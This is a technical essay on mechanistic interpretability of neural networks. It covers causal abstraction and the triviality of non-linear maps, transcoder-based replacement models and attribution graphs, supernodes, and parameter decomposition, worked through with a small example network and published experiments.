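Philosophers met this problem when they asked what makes a physical system run a computation. Hilary Putnam suggested in the 1960s that a system runs a computation if we can map its states to the computation's states so that changes in one mirror changes in the other. Putnam (in 1988) and John Searle (in 1992) argued that naive versions of such accounts count almost any physical system as running almost any computation. Suppose a program passes through the states A, B, A, B while a stone in the sun warms from 10 to 11, 12 and 13 degrees. If we label 10 and 12 "A" and 11 and 13 "B", the stone counts as running the program.

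David Chalmers responded that a physical system must share the computation's causal structure. On his account, each component of the computation's state needs its own part of the system, and the parts must affect each other as the components do. The stone fails because the labels cover only what happened, not what would have happened from another starting state. Causal abstraction has similar requirements. According to Geiger and colleagues, people have presumed that such requirements would rule out trivial cases.

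### A proof that a match exists

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that they do not. The theorem permits any reversible map of each layer's activations and considers only interventions whose values some input can produce. Any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction under translation of any network that meets five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can form a numbered list, as all texts can.
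2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
3. In every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible answer.
4. The network has room to give each of the algorithm's variables its own unit, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in every layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The task of comparing two pairs of symbols illustrates the construction. Suppose a network gives each of the sixteen inputs a different pattern of activations in some layer, and we want to match that layer with B1.

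1. We number the inputs from 1 to 16 and re-describe the layer with two coordinates, R and S. On every input, both equal the input's number.
2. We assign R to B1 and use a table to convert it. Numbers whose first pair matches become 1, and the others become 0. S is left over.
3. An interchange intervention replaces R and keeps S. If input 1 is (0,0,0,0) and input 10 is (1,0,0,1), putting the first input's R into a run on the second gives R = 1 and S = 10. No input produces this combination, so we may choose which activations it stands for. With B1 at 1 and a second pair that differs, the answer should be "no", so we choose a pattern that makes the network answer "no".

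Sixteen of the 256 combinations of R and S occur naturally, and we choose the activations for the other 240. Every intervention then succeeds because we arranged its result in advance. We could replace B1 with a variable that stores the first symbol, change the tables, and get another perfect match. There are always more unused patterns, because activations are real numbers and a small enough change to a pattern leaves the answer the same.

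The second assumption matters most here, and our example network violates it. H1 and H2 are both 0 whether the first pair is (0,0) or (1,1), so no re-description of the first hidden layer can recover the first symbol. An algorithm therefore can't be an abstraction of a network that discards information the algorithm needs. But trained networks may keep traces of nearly everything. The researchers trained a network on a version of this task in which each symbol is a list of four numbers, and no two of the 1,280,000 inputs they tested produced the same activations. They also proved that transformers with random weights almost surely produce different activations for different inputs, if we ignore the limited precision of computer arithmetic.

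The traces can be very faint. In the first hidden layer, the closest pairs of inputs that agreed on both comparisons were about 19 times closer together than the closest pairs that did not, compared with about 2 times among the raw inputs. An algorithm that needs to tell apart inputs that agree on both comparisons has to rely on tiny differences that the rest of the network may ignore.

### Increasingly powerful maps

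A proof that a map exists doesn't show that anyone can find it. The researchers therefore ran distributed alignment search with no map (so that variables had to match groups of units), with a linear map, and with a reversible neural network, which can learn non-linear maps. On the equality task, IIA for the three-gate algorithm fell substantially in the third hidden layer with linear maps, but was nearly perfect in all three layers with the non-linear map. The most powerful non-linear map also reached over 80% IIA on a network with random weights, where guessing would give about 50%.

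The one exception was the rival algorithm that stores only the first symbol, which stayed at an IIA of about 50% with all three kinds of map. With 1,000 training interventions, the non-linear map scored over 99% on those interventions, but with 1,280,000 it never passed 55%, even on its training data. It could apparently memorise a small set of interventions but not a large one. Geiger and colleagues describe the paper's maps as strikingly hard to find, but that description fits this algorithm better than the others.

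A second task gives clearer evidence, because the researchers knew which algorithm each network ran. The input has three pairs of symbols, and the answer is "yes" if the second pair matches and at least one other pair does too. Algorithm P computes whether pairs one and two both match and whether pairs two and three both match, then checks whether either is true. Algorithm Q computes whether pair two matches and whether pair one or three does, then checks whether both are true. Neither algorithm's variables determine the other's, so the two are incomparable. The researchers trained some networks to store P's variables in the second hidden layer and others to store Q's, then scored both algorithms on each network.

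| Network trained to run | IIA of its own algorithm, linear map | IIA of the rival, linear map | IIA of the rival, non-linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Perfect | About 75% | Almost perfect |
| Q | Perfect | About 65% | Perfect |

The linear map picked out the right algorithm both times, and the non-linear map could hardly distinguish them.

The paper also tested Pythia language models of four sizes on the indirect-object task. The algorithm had one variable, which recorded whether the giver was the first or second person named in the sentence. Only the two larger models learned the task, yet with non-linear maps the algorithm reached an IIA of 100% on randomly initialised models of every size. In the largest model, which began to learn the task around training step 3,000, a map with eight layers scored almost perfectly at every stage of training, while a linear map's score rose roughly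 in step with the model's accuracy. A model with random weights can't identify indirect objects, so the non-linear map must have supplied that ability.

### A translation that rewrites the answer

The circuit with the variables D1 and D2, in which D2 already holds the final answer, raises the same suspicion, and its map is small enough to write out. Geiger and colleagues translate the circuit into the three-gate algorithm as follows.

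| D1 | D2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

On the input (1,0,0,1), D1 is 0 and D2 is 1, so B1 and B2 are both 0. To set B1 to 1 and keep B2 at 0, we change D1 to 1 and D2 to 0, following the second row of the table. The output becomes 0, as the three-gate algorithm predicts, but only because the intervention overwrote the answer itself. Holding B2 at 1 for every input is even stranger, because D2 would always have to equal D1. We would have to wire D1 into D2, and the original circuit has no such connection.

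No linear translation of D1 and D2 can do this. If the coordinates for B1 and B2 were weighted sums of D1 and D2, then D2 would be the sum of a contribution from B1's coordinate, p₁ when B1 is 1 and p₀ when it is 0, and a contribution from B2's, q₁ when B2 is 1 and q₀ when it is 0. The answer has to be 1 when B1 and B2 agree, so p₁ + q₁ = 1 and p₀ + q₀ = 1, and 0 when they differ, so p₁ + q₀ = 0 and p₀ + q₁ = 0. These equations contradict each other, because the four contributions add up to 2 by the first two and 0 by the last two.

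### Which translations should count?

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem. They regard it as a stronger triviality argument than Putnam's or Searle's because it holds even when implementation must meet causal demands. They still keep their definition of implementation, because even a contrived translation gives perfect control. In their view, an implemented algorithm need not be a good explanation. This keeps the definition simple, but anyone who wants to explain a network still has to choose among the translations.

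The strictest choice is to allow only constructive abstraction, as Méloux and colleagues do. This suits simulated systems whose builders know the parts, but it fails on networks that spread information over shared units, including the trained equality networks.

Linear maps are the usual compromise. Researchers used them to recover the right algorithm in networks with known algorithms, and they exclude the D1 and D2 translation. Neuroscientists also have a practical reason to use them, since they treat information that a linear map can read out as easy for later stages to use. But the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity, and the restriction makes abstraction non-transitive. Linear maps can also mislead, since *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* found that they sometimes scored above the model's own accuracy. A researcher who uses them to test whether networks encode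 variables linearly is also assuming part of the answer.

Some philosophers would restrict interventions to meaningful representations, following Jerry Fodor's slogan "no computation without representation". Geiger and colleagues count a state as representing a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and the state can be wrong. But an internal state often gets its meaning from its causal role, and we learn that role by finding out which algorithm the network runs, so the restriction can be circular. If the permitted translations are too loose, we will find too many representations as well as too many algorithms. An independent account of meaning would avoid the circularity, but it would need a basis other than prediction and control.

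Testing on new inputs is more useful in practice. The perfect scores on random Pythia models came from new sentences, but the names in them also occurred in the training data. When the researchers used separate sets of names for training and testing, they could no longer find a match in the random version of the largest model. In the trained version, the non-linear map still scored 100% and the linear map did reasonably well. This is good evidence that the random model's score depended on particular names. Still, for a network that meets the five assumptions, the theorem guarantees that some map works on every input, including untried names, so requiring generalisation only limits which maps researchers can learn from a sample.

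The last proposal is to prefer simple maps. During the training of the largest Pythia model, maps with one or two layers eventually matched the algorithm as well as the eight-layer map did, so the complexity a map needs may indicate how directly a network encodes a variable. But it is hard to decide how much accuracy to give up for a simpler map. Researchers had the same debate about probes, small models that predict a property from a network's activations. A powerful probe can memorise its training data, so they proposed controls for memorisation, measures of a probe's description length, and plots of accuracy against complexity. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* concludes that researchers never resolved the debate and advises them to choose maps case by case.

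### Do networks encode variables linearly?

If networks always encoded their variables linearly, the choice would be easier. Geiger and colleagues list studies that used linear maps to locate variables in tasks such as arithmetic, sentiment analysis, factual recall and judging whether statements are true. These successes show that linear encoding is common, but most of the studies assumed linearity, so they would have missed variables encoded in other ways.

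The clearest counterexample comes from Csordás and colleagues, who in 2024 trained small recurrent networks (networks that read a sequence one item at a time) to repeat sequences of symbols. The networks stored each symbol as a direction and its position as the size of the activation along that direction. If the same symbol comes first and second, with sizes of, say, 10 and 1, the network stores a single activation of size 11 along that symbol's direction. Dividing the activation space into separate directions then cannot separate the first symbol from the second. Another team reported a non-linear representation of the board in a model trained on the board game Othello, but a later team questioned that conclusion.

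The two papers describe the evidence from large language models differently. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* cites strong evidence for non-linear encoding, including days of the week that lie on a circle and numbers that lie on a helix. Geiger and colleagues classify circular encodings as linear but multi-dimensional, and know of no variable in a pretrained large language model that has a non-linear encoding. Much of this disagreement is about what "linear" means. A day of the week on a circle doesn't lie along one direction, but a linear map can still isolate the plane that contains the circle, and an interchange intervention can replace everything in that plane. Circles are therefore evidence against searching for single directions, but not against using linear maps. Geiger and colleagues still expect researchers to have to deal with more complicated shapes, and cite work from 2026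 on the geometry that models develop.

### Levels depend on the permitted maps

An abstraction claim is incomplete without a specified class of permitted maps. The three-gate algorithm and the circuit with D1 and D2 are at the same level if we allow every reversible translation. If we allow only linear translations of the intermediate variables, the algorithm no longer abstracts the circuit. The circuit doesn't abstract the algorithm either, at least if the algorithm's gates accept only 0 and 1, so the two become incomparable.

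Allowing more kinds of maps can add abstractions but never remove them. A match found with linear maps therefore still holds when non-linear maps are also allowed, but a failure to find a match may not. In the networks trained to run algorithm P, the evidence against algorithm Q was that its IIA was only about 75% with linear maps, and this evidence almost vanished with non-linear ones. Anyone who claims that a network runs P rather than Q has to say which maps they ruled out, and why.

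## Does a replacement model built from transcoders decompose the network or abstract it?

A replacement model is a second network, which researchers make by swapping some components of the original for trained imitations. It mostly neither decomposes the original nor abstracts it. Researchers can use it to find candidate variables for an abstraction of the original, but only interventions on the original can show whether those variables are right.

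Researchers build replacement models because MLP layers are hard to trace. A feature usually draws on many neurons, each with its own non-linear function. To trace how one feature affects another through an MLP layer, we would have to track all those neurons, and the result would hold for only one input.

### Imitating a layer and re-describing it

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, proposed to avoid the neurons altogether. A transcoder takes the same input x as an MLP layer and computes

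z = ReLU(W_enc·x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec·z + b_dec

The list z holds the activations of the transcoder's features. Each row of W_enc is the direction that one feature reads, each column of W_dec is the direction that one feature writes, and b_enc and b_dec are constants. Training minimises

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ × (sum of the activations in z)

The first term measures how far the transcoder's output is from the real layer's output. The second penalises feature activity so that only a few features are active at a time, and λ sets how much accuracy to give up for this sparsity.

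When two layers each have a transcoder, the direct contribution of an earlier feature to a later one at the same token is the earlier feature's activation times a weight. This weight is the same for every input because it depends only on the direction the earlier feature writes and the direction the later one reads. Dunefsky and colleagues could tell from similar weights that one feature in GPT-2 small mainly responds to Polish surnames, without looking at any text that activated it.

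A sparse autoencoder has the same architecture as a transcoder, but it is trained to reconstruct its own input. It approximates a layer's activations as a sum of a few feature directions. If we add back the remainder that the features miss, the next layer receives the original activations, so nothing in the network has to change. This redescribes the activations, but it is not quite a translation, because there are usually more features than units and many combinations of features never occur.

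A transcoder models how an output is computed as well as what it contains. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, calls this a switch from modelling representation to modelling computation, and admits that he underestimated it at the time. A sparse autoencoder with accurate, interpretable features may be awkward for tracing a computation, but it does not mislead about what the activations contain. A transcoder can be just as accurate and interpretable and still compute the output differently from the network.

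*Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a transformer whose MLP outputs are, by design, sums of a few known vectors, one for each active neuron. The transcoder's vectors matched the known ones better than the autoencoder's did, with an average cosine similarity (a measure of how closely two directions align) 53% higher. This test favours the transcoder, because the network's MLP layers already have the sparse form that a transcoder assumes.

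### Replacing every MLP layer

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built replacement models with a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They trained all the layers' features together, summing the reconstruction errors over layers. The replacement model uses the transcoder's reconstructions in place of every MLP output and keeps the original attention heads.

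They trained transcoders with 300,000 to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model, and with up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. In the largest transcoders, an average of 88 features were active per token for the research model and 235 for Haiku. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined a transcoder for Google's Gemma 3 4B that uses about 262,000 features to replace a layer of 10,240 neurons, or 26 features per neuron.

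The largest replacement of the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues excluded easy cases by choosing prompts on which the original was right but less than 80% confident. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model, but on prompts for its own tasks, so the two figures are not comparable. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 MLP layers of an image generator, which still produced qualitatively the same images, though not identical ones.

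### Exactness on one prompt

A replacement model that gives a different answer half the time is a poor guide to any particular answer. Errors also compound from layer to layer, as they can in a chain of approximate abstractions. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt they study:

1. They run the original model on the prompt and record everything.
2. They fix the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, at their recorded values.
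3. They do the same with the normalisation denominators, the numbers by which the model divides a token's list to keep its size in check.
4. At each layer and token, they add an error term, equal to the real MLP output minus the transcoder's reconstruction.

On that prompt, the local replacement model reproduces the original's activations and outputs exactly. Because the recorded values are fixed, each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms. Researchers can draw these contributions as the edges of an attribution graph.

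The error terms would make the local replacement match the original network on the chosen input, however bad the transcoder. Suppose we replace the first hidden layer of the example network with a transcoder that always outputs 0. On the input (1,0,0,1), the real activations are (1,0,0,1), so the error terms are also (1,0,0,1). With these added, the network outputs "yes", as the original does. But the error terms are constants, so if we change the last input to 0, the local replacement still outputs "yes", while the original outputs "no".

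A better question is how much of the result depends on the error terms. Ameisen and colleagues calculate a replacement score, the share of influence on the output that we can trace back through features to the prompt's tokens. On one example prompt, the score was 0.61 for the cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 for per-layer transcoders. When a request for malware was written in scrambled capitals, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so nobody could trace what activated the features behind the model's refusal.

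Freezing the attention patterns leaves out part of the computation even when the error terms are small. In one test, the text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". Haiku continues with "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally". The graph leaves out the interesting part, which is that the model attended to that word because the word before it was also "Aunt". In Craver's terms, the graph omits a component of the activity, namely whatever computes the attention pattern.

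### Classifying the steps

| Step | Effect on the causal model | Composition or abstraction? |
|---|---|---|
| Swap an MLP layer for a transcoder | Replaces the structural functions that produce the layer's output | Neither, since the result is a different system |
| Use more features than neurons | Adds variables | Neither, and abstraction would remove variables |
| Add error terms | Adds constants that restore one run | Neither |
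| Freeze attention and normalisation | Holds variables at their values from one run | Neither, since this is an intervention |
| Prune the attribution graph | Deletes nodes and edges | Containment, as with any subgraph |

Ameisen and colleagues' default pruning removes about nine nodes in ten and costs about 20% of the explained behaviour.

The first row needs some defence, because the transcoder has something in common with the layer it replaces. If we merge all the neurons of each MLP layer into a single variable, the layer's output, then the original and the replacement have the same variables and nearly the same structural functions. They therefore share an approximate abstraction, just as two sorting programs share an input-output table. But people build transcoders to see inside the layer, and this abstraction leaves out the inside.

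A transcoder for the example network shows how much the inside can differ. Since only the sums H1 + H2 and H3 + H4 matter to later layers, we can replace the four H units with twelve features, one for each input in which at least one pair differs. The feature for (1,0,0,1) is

ReLU(X1 − X2 − X3 + X4 − 1)

This feature is 1 on that input and 0 on the other fifteen, and it adds 1 to both sums. The other eleven features work the same way, each adding 1 to whichever sums its input requires. This transcoder gets both sums right on all sixteen inputs, so every answer is unchanged. It is also sparser, with 0.75 features active on average compared with 1 unit in the original layer, so it scores better on the training objective.

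It is nevertheless a lookup table, whereas the original compares symbols. We can't match B1 and B2 to separate groups of features, because the four features for inputs in which both pairs differ would belong to both groups. The two versions can also give different answers on inputs outside the sixteen permitted ones. On (2,0,0,0), the original outputs 0.02, or "no". In the imitation, three features are active, the sums become 4 and 2 instead of 2 and 0, and the answer is "yes".

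### What would make it an abstraction

A replacement model could still approximate an abstraction of the original if interventions had matching effects in both. We can map states and interventions between the two models. The transcoder computes its features from the residual stream, so any state of the original determines a value for every feature. To change a feature in the original, researchers add the corresponding change in what it writes to the MLP outputs. The commuting condition requires nearly the same feature values whether we make the change in the original and read off the features, or make it in the replacement model and run that.

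The state map has to reach every state of the higher-level model. Even with a perfect result, this condition can hold only for the feature combinations that occur, because a residual stream of a few thousand numbers can't produce every combination of millions of features. In the lookup table, for example, only one of the twelve features is ever active on a permitted input. The replacement also isn't a translation as long as it needs error terms, which carry information the features don't capture.

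### Tests under intervention

Ameisen and colleagues came close to testing this condition directly. They perturbed the local replacement model and the original in the same place, with attention patterns frozen in both, and compared the resulting changes in later layers. One layer after the perturbation, the changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Agreement was much worse in subsequent layers, especially in the size of the changes. Larger transcoders reconstructed the MLP outputs more accurately but were, if anything, slightly less faithful in this test, so accuracy on ordinary inputs is evidently not a reliable sign of agreement under intervention.

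The researchers also tested whether the graphs predict which features influence which. On 20 prompts, they ablated every feature in the original model and recorded the change in later features. The rank correlation between the graphs' predictions and the measured effects was 0.72. This is good support for using the graphs to decide what to investigate, but a rank correlation measures only how well they predict the order of the effects.

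Some agreement in such experiments is guaranteed. Once attention is frozen, the direct effect of one feature on another is a fixed sum, so the measured effect must match it if the researchers intervene up to the layer where the second feature reads its input. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the informative cases are knock-on effects, where one feature changes a second, which then changes a third.

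Individual cases show both successes and failures. On the sum 36 + 59, the graph for Haiku has one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 while keeping the tens digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

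*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that closely resembles an interchange intervention. Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin", and the graph includes features for Texas. The researchers suppressed these features and activated features for California, which they had found using a sentence about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". The graph also contains a more direct route from Dallas to "Austin", so the experiment supports an intermediate step through Texas but doesn't show that it is the only route.

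### When the imitation takes another route

We designed the lookup table above, but Olah's toy model shows that training can find something similar. In his experiment, the original network computes the absolute value of each number in a list, using two units per number, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). (The example network compares a pair in the same way, since H1 + H2 is the absolute value of X1 − X2.) A transcoder trained on varied lists recovered almost exactly these units.

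Olah then made 5% of the training data the same list, with 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder learned a feature that recognised this list and produced the whole answer at once, although the original has no such unit. The feature appears because it lets the transcoder handle a common input with one active feature, where the faithful solution needs three. Olah found that whether it appeared depended on the product of how often the list was repeated and how heavily training penalised activity.

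Such a feature also gives wrong predictions about small changes. For example, ReLU(x1 + x2 + x3 − 2), which writes its value to all three places, correctly maps (1,1,1) to (1,1,1). If we lower x1 to 0.5 and no other feature becomes active, it gives (0.5,0.5,0.5), while the original gives (0.5,1,1).

Olah's proposed remedy is to penalise the imitation when its Jacobian differs from the original's. A layer's Jacobian is the table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. In the original, each output responds only to its own input, while in the imitation it responds to all three. With the penalty, the memorising feature disappeared, though some of the other features remained slightly distorted. Olah presents this work as preliminary, and he doubts that a perfect match is desirable in real models, where features that share neurons probably blur the Jacobian.

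Olah also notes that ordinary transcoders can stray only so far from the original network. Each one imitates a single layer, so the replacement has to match the original's state after every step. A cross-layer transcoder has more freedom, since a feature in an early layer can write straight into a late one. Its sparsity penalty also encourages this. The penalty on a feature is λ·tanh(c·s·a), where a is its activation, s is the overall size of what it writes to all layers, and c is a constant. If a and c are 1, a feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of two layers has a penalty of 0.89λ, because s is √2, while two features that each write such a vector to one layer have a total penalty of 1.52λ.

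A cross-layer transcoder is useful when several layers merely amplify one signal. For a prompt that asks for the country of Copenhagen by analogy with Zagreb and Croatia, layer-by-layer transcoders gave a path of seven successive Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder reduced to features in the first layer. But the layer-by-layer version also contained Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforced each other, and the cross-layer graph lacked these interactions. Ameisen and colleagues accept that if the original model has them too, the cross-layer account is unfaithful.

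### Features that match neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski found that some transcoder features nearly copy a single neuron of the original network rather than replace it. These "neuron features" read and write nearly the same directions as the neuron. Across 13 public transcoders, they were a minority of the dictionary but often accounted for about half or more of all feature activity in late layers. They were rare in early layers.

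Neuron features are the part of a replacement model that comes closest to decomposing the network, because each stands for an actual part of it. They also accounted for most of the agreement between the transcoder's Jacobian and the real layer's. When the researchers trained a transcoder with 32,000 features twice from different random starting points, about 94% of the neuron features reappeared in the second run, compared with about 9% of the others. A feature that depends on the random starting point is unlikely to be a component of the network.

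The paper concludes that only neuron features correspond stably to something in the layer. This is less clear for very wide transcoders. With a million features, about 22,000 recurred between runs, and only half of those were neuron features. Neuron features also match their neurons only loosely, since each is typically active about a third as often as its neuron.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also built a replacement model without a transcoder. They kept only the most active neurons in each layer and trained one linear map to correct the result. This model's next-token predictions were closer to the original's than those of the transcoders, though it reproduced the MLP outputs less accurately. Ameisen and colleagues, who did not use the correction, had found neurons worse than transcoders on both measures. Part of the improvement may come from training the map on predictions as well as outputs,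 which ordinary transcoder training does not do.

Transcoders kept some advantages. In a test on 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature for each phrase responded to the right phrase in 76% of cases, while the best neuron did so in almost none. An analyst who wants variables that stand for specific concepts may therefore find transcoders more useful, even though they are less faithful.

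### Is a checked imitation enough?

Lindsey and colleagues use attribution graphs as a source of hypotheses, which they test by intervening on the original model. They do not claim that the replacement model works like the original. They label and group the features before they see the results, and they give most weight to changes in the original model's final answer, which do not depend on the transcoder. If activating the California features makes Haiku answer "Sacramento", that is evidence about Haiku, even though the hypothesis came from the replacement model.

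This is a good defence of a limited kind of claim. The Dallas experiments support a small causal model with a variable for the state, and this model abstracts part of what Haiku does on a few prompts. Researchers used the transcoder only to find a candidate for that variable. They can make the same kind of claim using directions found with distributed alignment search, and in both cases the evidence comes from the interventions.

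To get a clear effect from the interventions, the researchers usually had to set features to negative multiples of their normal values, although a feature's activation is never negative in normal operation. These tests therefore fail Craver and colleagues' matching condition, which requires interventions to keep a part within its normal range. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the negative values are necessary because the features capture only part of each variable. The swap between Texas and California comes closer to meeting the condition, since the values for California came from a real prompt, but some other swaps needed stronger injections.

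Intervention experiments also support only what the researchers looked for. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are selected successes. We learn something about the network when an experiment confirms a path in a graph, but much less when the graph shows no path, because the influence could run through an error term or a frozen attention pattern. It could also depend on a suppressed feature, since the graphs normally include only active features. In Haiku, for example, features for refusing to answer are active by default, and features for familiar names switch them off, so the cause of an answer can be a feature that does not appear in the graph.

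## Are supernodes and parameter components parts or abstractions?

An attribution graph covers one prompt, and its edges show how much the active features contribute to one another and to the output. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so researchers prune the graph and then group the remaining features into supernodes, which appear as boxes in published diagrams.

### From graph to diagram

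Ameisen and colleagues prune a graph in three steps:

1. They ignore the sign of each edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1.
2. They multiply these shares along every path from a node to the output and add up the paths. The total is the node's influence.
3. They keep the most influential nodes until these account for about 80% of all influence, then keep the edges that carry about 98% of what remains.

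For one prompt that asks for an acronym, these settings left 55 nodes and a completeness score of 0.70, while less aggressive pruning left 236 nodes and a score of 0.87. The score measures how much of the input to the important nodes the graph accounts for, and pruned nodes count against it. Pruning does not make the description more abstract, because it only selects a subgraph.

In a prompt whose answer is "DAG", for "Digital Analytics Group", three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts. Ameisen and colleagues group them into one supernode because only the word's first letter matters here and all three features promote the same later nodes.

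Lindsey and colleagues did the same for the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas. In their diagram, "Dallas" promotes "Texas", "capital" promotes "say a capital", and both routes lead to "say Austin". They tested the diagram by suppressing one supernode at a time in the original model. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. Suppressing "say a capital" led the model to give answers that were not capitals.

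These results are good evidence for two separate routes. They are less specific than the result of the swap that made the model answer "Sacramento", because the diagram does not predict which capital the model will name once "Dallas" is gone.

### When a group acts as one variable

A supernode diagram treats a group as having a single strength and does not record each member's activation. Ameisen and colleagues plot each group's total activation as a fraction of its original value. Merging the activations this way is safe only if a given total has the same effect however it is divided among the members.

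Suppose two features, F1 and F2, both respond to Texas, and "say Austin" receives 2·F1 + 0.5·F2 and becomes active when this exceeds 3.

| Case | F1 | F2 | Total | Input to "say Austin" | Active? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the prompt | 3 | 1 | 4 | 6.5 | Yes |
| Both halved | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 3.25 | Yes |
| Only F1 lowered | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | No |
| Only F2 left | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | No |

Setting the "Texas" supernode to 2 therefore has no definite effect. Yet its two features have similar meanings and both promote "say Austin", so they satisfy Ameisen and colleagues' rule that members of a supernode should affect later nodes in the same direction.

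The group acts as one variable only if every later node weights its members in the same proportions. Using 4·F1 + F2 as the group's value instead of the total would work for "say Austin", but no single number would predict both that node and one that weighted the two features equally. H1 and H2 in the example network meet the condition, because every unit in the second hidden layer weights them equally.

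In the suppression experiments, researchers multiply every member of a group by the same factor. This has a definite effect on a given prompt, so a supernode can be a sound variable for this one kind of intervention, just as the three group totals in the voting example were sound for advertisements. But a change further back may not scale the members equally. Suppressing "Dallas" might lower F1 to 1 and leave F2 alone. The total would be 2, as if we had halved both, but "say Austin" would be inactive. We cannot detect this problem from the arrow between two supernodes, because the arrow is a weighted average of the members' edges, which we can calculate for any grouping.

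### Who chooses the groups?

Ameisen and colleagues group features into supernodes by hand. They tried clustering features by write direction and by connections in the graph, but no automated method covered all the groupings they needed. Their criterion changes with the claim they want to illustrate. One "Michael Jordan" supernode includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to the player, because on that prompt the feature contributes to the same path as the others.

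Craver would not object to groups that depend on the activity, since components in his account also depend on it. The features in a supernode may all be components of producing the answer. This does not show that the group is a further component between them and the whole, since a group made by lumping H1 and H3 together also passes the tests for components.

Dependence on the prompt causes more trouble for the view that supernodes are abstractions. Ameisen and colleagues took twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. Supernodes labelled "say during" on different prompts would therefore have different members, and the shared label is justified only if those members are interchangeable. The researchers acknowledge that grouping by hand probably loses information and makes it hard to study whether a mechanism generalises.

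*Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* describes a pipeline that replaces the analyst's judgement with fixed rules. The pipeline keeps the influential nodes of an attribution graph, generates extra prompts that each isolate a concept, and measures every feature's activation on them. It then labels features by applying thresholds to these activations, and groups features with matching labels into a supernode. The rules are repeatable, but they depend on when features are active, and two features could be active on exactly the same prompts and still have different effects on later nodes.

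An interchange intervention could test a grouping from either source. Researchers could record the activations of the "Texas" features on a prompt about Houston, substitute them for the corresponding activations on the Dallas prompt, and check whether the later groups and the answer stay the same. If they do, the two sets of activations represent the same value.

### Splitting the weights

Supernodes are built from features of a replacement model. Parameter decomposition needs no replacement because it divides up the network's own weights. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) trains a set of components to add up to the original weights. The few components most responsible for an output should reproduce it on their own, and each component should span as few layers and independent directions as possible. But each component was as large as the whole network, and researchers had to decide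 beforehand how many components an input would use.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, removed both difficulties. They write each weight matrix W as a sum of simple matrices called subcomponents:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

A subcomponent reads one number from the incoming activations, a weighted sum with weights v, and writes that number along one direction u. A matrix may have more subcomponents than rows or columns. For each subcomponent, a small trained network predicts its causal importance g on the current input, between 0 and 1. The researchers then multiply the subcomponent by

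m = g + (1 − g)·r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. If g is 1, the subcomponent stays intact, and if g is 0, it can shrink by any amount. Training penalises large values of g, changes in the network's output, and any gap between W and the sum of the subcomponents.

The first layer of the example network splits into two subcomponents. One reads X1 − X2 and writes it to H1 with a plus sign and to H2 with a minus sign. The other does the same with X3 − X4, H3 and H4. When X1 and X2 are equal, their difference is 0, so removing the first subcomponent changes nothing. When they differ, removing only that subcomponent switches the answer.

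On (1,0,0,1), however, removing both subcomponents leaves the answer at "yes", because both pairs then look matched. If we tested only this joint removal, we would wrongly call both subcomponents unnecessary. Bushnaq and co-authors therefore require the output to stay the same under every combination of removals, including partial ones.

Random values of m rarely expose a violation in this case. If we shrink the two subcomponents by independent random amounts, the answer changes only when one factor is less than about 0.5% of the other, which happens about once in 200 draws. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, address this weakness by also training against masks optimised to do as much damage as possible.

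### How many pieces?

The same first layer also splits into four subcomponents, one for the weights into each unit. The network then needs H1's subcomponent only when the first pair is (1,0), and H2's only when it is (0,1). Both splits add up to the layer's weights and need the same number of subcomponents on every input, so the 2025 objective does not favor either split.

The 2026 version adds a penalty that is larger for one subcomponent needed on half of the inputs than for two subcomponents each needed on a quarter, so it favours the four pieces. The researchers added the penalty because some subcomponents seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, depending on whether the number they read was positive or negative. In the example network, though, both halves help to detect a difference in the first pair. The penalty, rather than the network's behaviour, determines whether this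 comparison has one component or two.

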